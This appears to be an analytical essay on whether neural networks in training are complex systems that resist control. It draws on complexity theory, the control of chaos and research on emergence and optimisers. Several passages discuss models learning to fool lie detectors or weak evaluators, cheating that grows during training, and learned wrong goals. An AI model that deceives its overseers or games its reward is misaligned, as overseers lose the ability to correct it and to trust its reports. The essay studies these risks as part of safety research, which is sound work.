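Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) offer a test for the first premise in *Measuring complexity*. A complex system must meet five conditions: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to its environment. It must also show at least one of eight products, which include nonlinearity, self-organisation and robustness. A post on LessWrong, an online forum, applies this test to a network in training and concludes that the network passes. Some criteria fit much better than others.

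Large neural networks are large enough to count as complex systems. A beehive has about 100,000 bees, while a large model has more units than that and up to roughly a trillion connections between them.

Training also fits Wiesner and Ladyman's description of feedback well: the parts of a system interact in ways that depend on their earlier interactions. In training, the signals that pass along a connection change its weight, which affects the signals that pass along it next time. Their main example of feedback is a pair of equations for predators and prey, and equations of the same form describe the cycle of sharpness and oscillation at the edge of stability. This kind of feedback stops when training ends, because the weights no longer change.

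Disorder is harder to find in neural networks. Wiesner and Ladyman define it as randomness, or a lack of correlation. If each possible link in a network exists with probability p, they measure disorder by the variance p(1 − p), which is zero when every link exists. Many artificial networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so their wiring has no disorder of this kind. Training does involve some disorder, because the starting weights and mini-batches are random.

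The LessWrong post instead takes disorder to mean decentralised control. Each weight's gradient is the product of a signal passing forwards along the connection and an error signal passing backwards, so its update doesn't account for the simultaneous changes to other weights. In the tomato network at a learning rate of 1.1, changing w₁ alone would multiply the error by −0.1, nearly removing it. But training applies the full correction to both weights at once, which multiplies the error by −1.2.

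Even so, a network is less decentralised than a beehive, where each bee reacts to the heat around it. The backward signals all come from a single loss and measure how much each weight affects it.

Openness fits neural network training least well of these properties. In physics it means that energy flows into a system, and the post substitutes training data and error signals for energy. But the iris network trained on the same 120 flowers at every step, and its training could still be erratic even though no new data entered after the start.

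A network needs only one of the products, and any network with a hidden layer has nonlinearity, because its output depends on weights multiplied together. Trained networks are also robust, in that they usually keep working after losing a small fraction of their units. Self-organisation is a less clear fit, because although nobody places induction heads in a language model, they form as training reduces a loss that people chose.

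So a network in training meets the criteria for a complex system, if they are read somewhat loosely. By Wiesner and Ladyman's account, however, the universe and many ordinary materials are complex systems too, and engineers control materials very well. One reader complained to Steinhardt that "complex" partly means "hard to understand and control", which would make the argument circular. Wiesner and Ladyman's criteria avoid this problem because none of them mentions control. But then meeting the criteria is no reason to expect control to fail, and the third premise needs its own evidence.

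### Emergence can make control easier

Steinhardt treats emergence as an obstacle because it prevents people from tracing a failure to a single component. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue almost the opposite. In their account, a system has emergent properties when a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict it without the details of its parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water using bulk quantities such as mass and pressure rather than the position and momentum of every molecule. Such quantities make a system easier to predict and give people ways to control it.

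Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Steinhardt also uses the word for abilities that appear as networks grow. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues reply that a jump in scores is not enough to show emergence. They argue that researchers would have to find a new organisation inside the network that allows a simpler description of it.

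Networks have some useful large-scale quantities, such as the loss, which the central flow and scaling laws can predict, but neither predicts which goal a network will pursue. According to the LessWrong post, simple averages are unlikely to reveal a network's goals. The post also points out that safety is unlikely to be among the properties that appear whatever the details of a system, since probably only a small share of possible AI systems are safe. Controlling a network's goals would be much easier if researchers found a measurable quantity that predicted them.

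### Drivers, planners and weights

New roads fill up because each driver wants a shorter journey, but a network's units and weights, unlike drivers, investors and animals, have no aims of their own. Steinhardt replies that groups of units might come to act like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist treatment. He adds that networks interact with users and other AI systems, which adapt to them. He conceded in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

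His point about interaction has since gained support from the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents that worked together resembled a market or an ant colony far more than a single network does. But the incident involved agents in use, so it provides little evidence about how an objective shapes one network during training.

Training also gives developers a power that planners lack because, as Krakauer and colleagues note, every component changes individually in systems that learn. A city planner with the same power could calculate how each driver's habits affect congestion, adjust all those habits slightly, and repeat this thousands of times. This is a strong reason to doubt that training will go wrong as road schemes do, at least on the quantity that the objective measures.

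That power does not extend to properties the loss doesn't measure, such as the difference between the tomato network's two weights. Steinhardt's conclusion that an objective alone doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour therefore seems right, but the experiments on underspecification and learned goals support it better than the comparison with cities does.

The reader who called the argument circular also objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly show a single attempt at control, whereas people who keep trying can learn from the results. Suppose that each correction aims to remove all the remaining error but has k times the intended effect, and so multiplies the error by 1 − k. If k is between 0.5 and 1.5, every attempt at least halves the error, and ten attempts leave less than a thousandth of it, so a rough idea of how the system responds is enough to control it. The error grows if k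 is above 2, or if k is negative, as it is when new roads make congestion worse. Even then, a planner who measures the traffic can see the mistake and try something else.

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers succeeded this way. Repetition is much less useful when the system adapts to the correction, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to a drug. If developers train a model against an imperfect lie detector, for example, the model may learn to tell lies that the detector misses, which would reduce the measured error while the real error grew.

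### Steering a chaotic system

A system can be chaotic and still be controllable. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with small, well-timed adjustments. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many orbits that repeat, but all of them are unstable, so even a slight deviation from one grows. The method is to choose the orbit with the best performance, wait until the system passes close to it, and then adjust one setting at each step to cancel the deviation.

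The logistic map, x(t+1) = αx(t)(1 − x(t)), is a simple case. At α = 4 it has an unstable fixed point at 0.75, and a small deviation d from that point becomes about −2d at the next step. Raising α by a small amount δ adds about 0.1875δ to the next value, so setting δ to about 10.7d cancels the deviation. If x is 0.753, the next value at α = 4 would be 0.744, which is twice as far from 0.75. Raising α to 4.032 makes it 0.7499, and later adjustments can be smaller.

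Control starts only after a delay. If α may change by at most 0.1, the run first has to come within about 0.009 of 0.75, which takes on the order of a hundred steps. A limit ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations of a chaotic map with two variables. They also found that random noise occasionally knocked the system out of its orbit, and it then wandered until it came close again. The method is ineffective if this happens often.

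The method does not require the system's equations, because one can estimate everything it needs from measurements. Within months, experimenters had used it on a physical system and could switch between two orbits at will. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended it to systems with more variables, and the review *The control of chaos* also covers ways to bring a system near its target. Ott and colleagues suggest that chaos can be "a great advantage" because a chaotic system offers many orbits to choose from, whereas small adjustments to a regular system change its motion only slightly.

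Developers could not apply this method to training by adjusting the learning rate, because the method needs a setting that moves the minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so changing the learning rate does not move it. Developers can instead lower the rate until the minimum becomes stable. The deeper difficulty is that the method needs a known target. A developer can read every weight in a network but does not know which weights would produce the intended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and this would be true even if training were not chaotic.

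### How rare optimisers are

Hägele and colleagues use the theory of dynamical systems to argue a different point, that AI systems will not act as optimisers without considerable effort. They reason that systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random has no chance of being one.

The rarity of optimisers depends on what counts as one. Suppose two quantities x and y change at the rates ax + by and cx + dy. This is gradient descent in infinitely small steps only if b and c are equal, and two numbers picked at random almost never are. But with a = d = −1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the system gets closer to x = y = 0 from every other starting point, and this remains true if the numbers change slightly. Systems that make steady progress towards a goal are therefore not infinitely rare in this family.

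They can still become very rare as the number of variables grows. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a simple illustration, if each of n independent quantities has an even chance of moving towards its target, all of them do so in only one system in 2ⁿ, or one in 1,024 for ten quantities.

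*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the argument would rule out far too much. The set of systems that do arithmetic or write grammatical English also has measure zero, yet developers build such systems, because training does not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this is correct and is the point, since developers have to work hard for almost every property they want. He considers it an open question how a very capable but imperfect model will fail. He argues that companies try to reduce a model's errors overall, without any real pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent.

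Systems that pursue the right goal are rare too, so rarity gives no reason to expect inconsistent behaviour rather than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Which one to expect depends on the properties that training rewards. Training on long tasks rewards steady pursuit of some goal, but training data that fit two goals equally well do not favour the right one, as the CoinRun agents showed. Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to the counting argument for scheming, so reasoning from rarity can make AI look either too dangerous or too safe.

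Hägele and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on picking systems at random. Small deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. If each action adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the variance after 100 actions is 100. If the agent also removes half its existing deviation with each action, the variance levels off at about 1.3. How erratic an agent becomes on long tasks therefore depends heavily on how well it notices and corrects its own mistakes, which training can improve.

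### Oversight from the start and limited aims

Some of Steinhardt's practical advice holds up even if the comparison with cities does not. He warns against starting training with error-prone evaluators and gradually improving them. The model could learn to fool the weak evaluators and refine its deception as they got better, much as a low dose of antibiotics lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance.

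Suppose fooling the best evaluators takes five improvements in a model's lying, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any attempt. If the evaluators become stricter one stage at a time, each improvement is rewarded as soon as it appears. Once rewards have made one improvement habitual, the next takes about 100 attempts, so all five take about 500. If the evaluators are at their strictest from the start, all five improvements have to appear together, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion per attempt. This reasoning relies only on the basic rule that rewarded actions become more likely. OpenAI's records of cheating that became more common during training fit it too.

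One reader objected that high-quality oversight becomes impossible once a model is far more capable than its overseers. Starting with the best available evaluators would still delay the problem but not solve it.

Steinhardt also advises developers not to rely on fine-tuning to repair a model that pre-training has left with bad goals. He suggests teaching the model throughout training to accept being switched off, for example, and to report its own possible mistakes. Brown and Young's maze agents, whose early goals survived later training, offer modest support for this advice. He also recommends using a variety of models, so that others might stop one that acquires an unwanted goal. But the models would have to differ in the right way, and the similar incidents at several companies suggest that separately trained models can share faults.

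Finally, he suggests training models to pursue each of a variety of goals only up to a certain point, in the hope that they learn to have limited aims in general. This depends on the kind of generalisation that the game-playing agents often got wrong. A model that had learned to stop in ten kinds of task might not stop in an eleventh.
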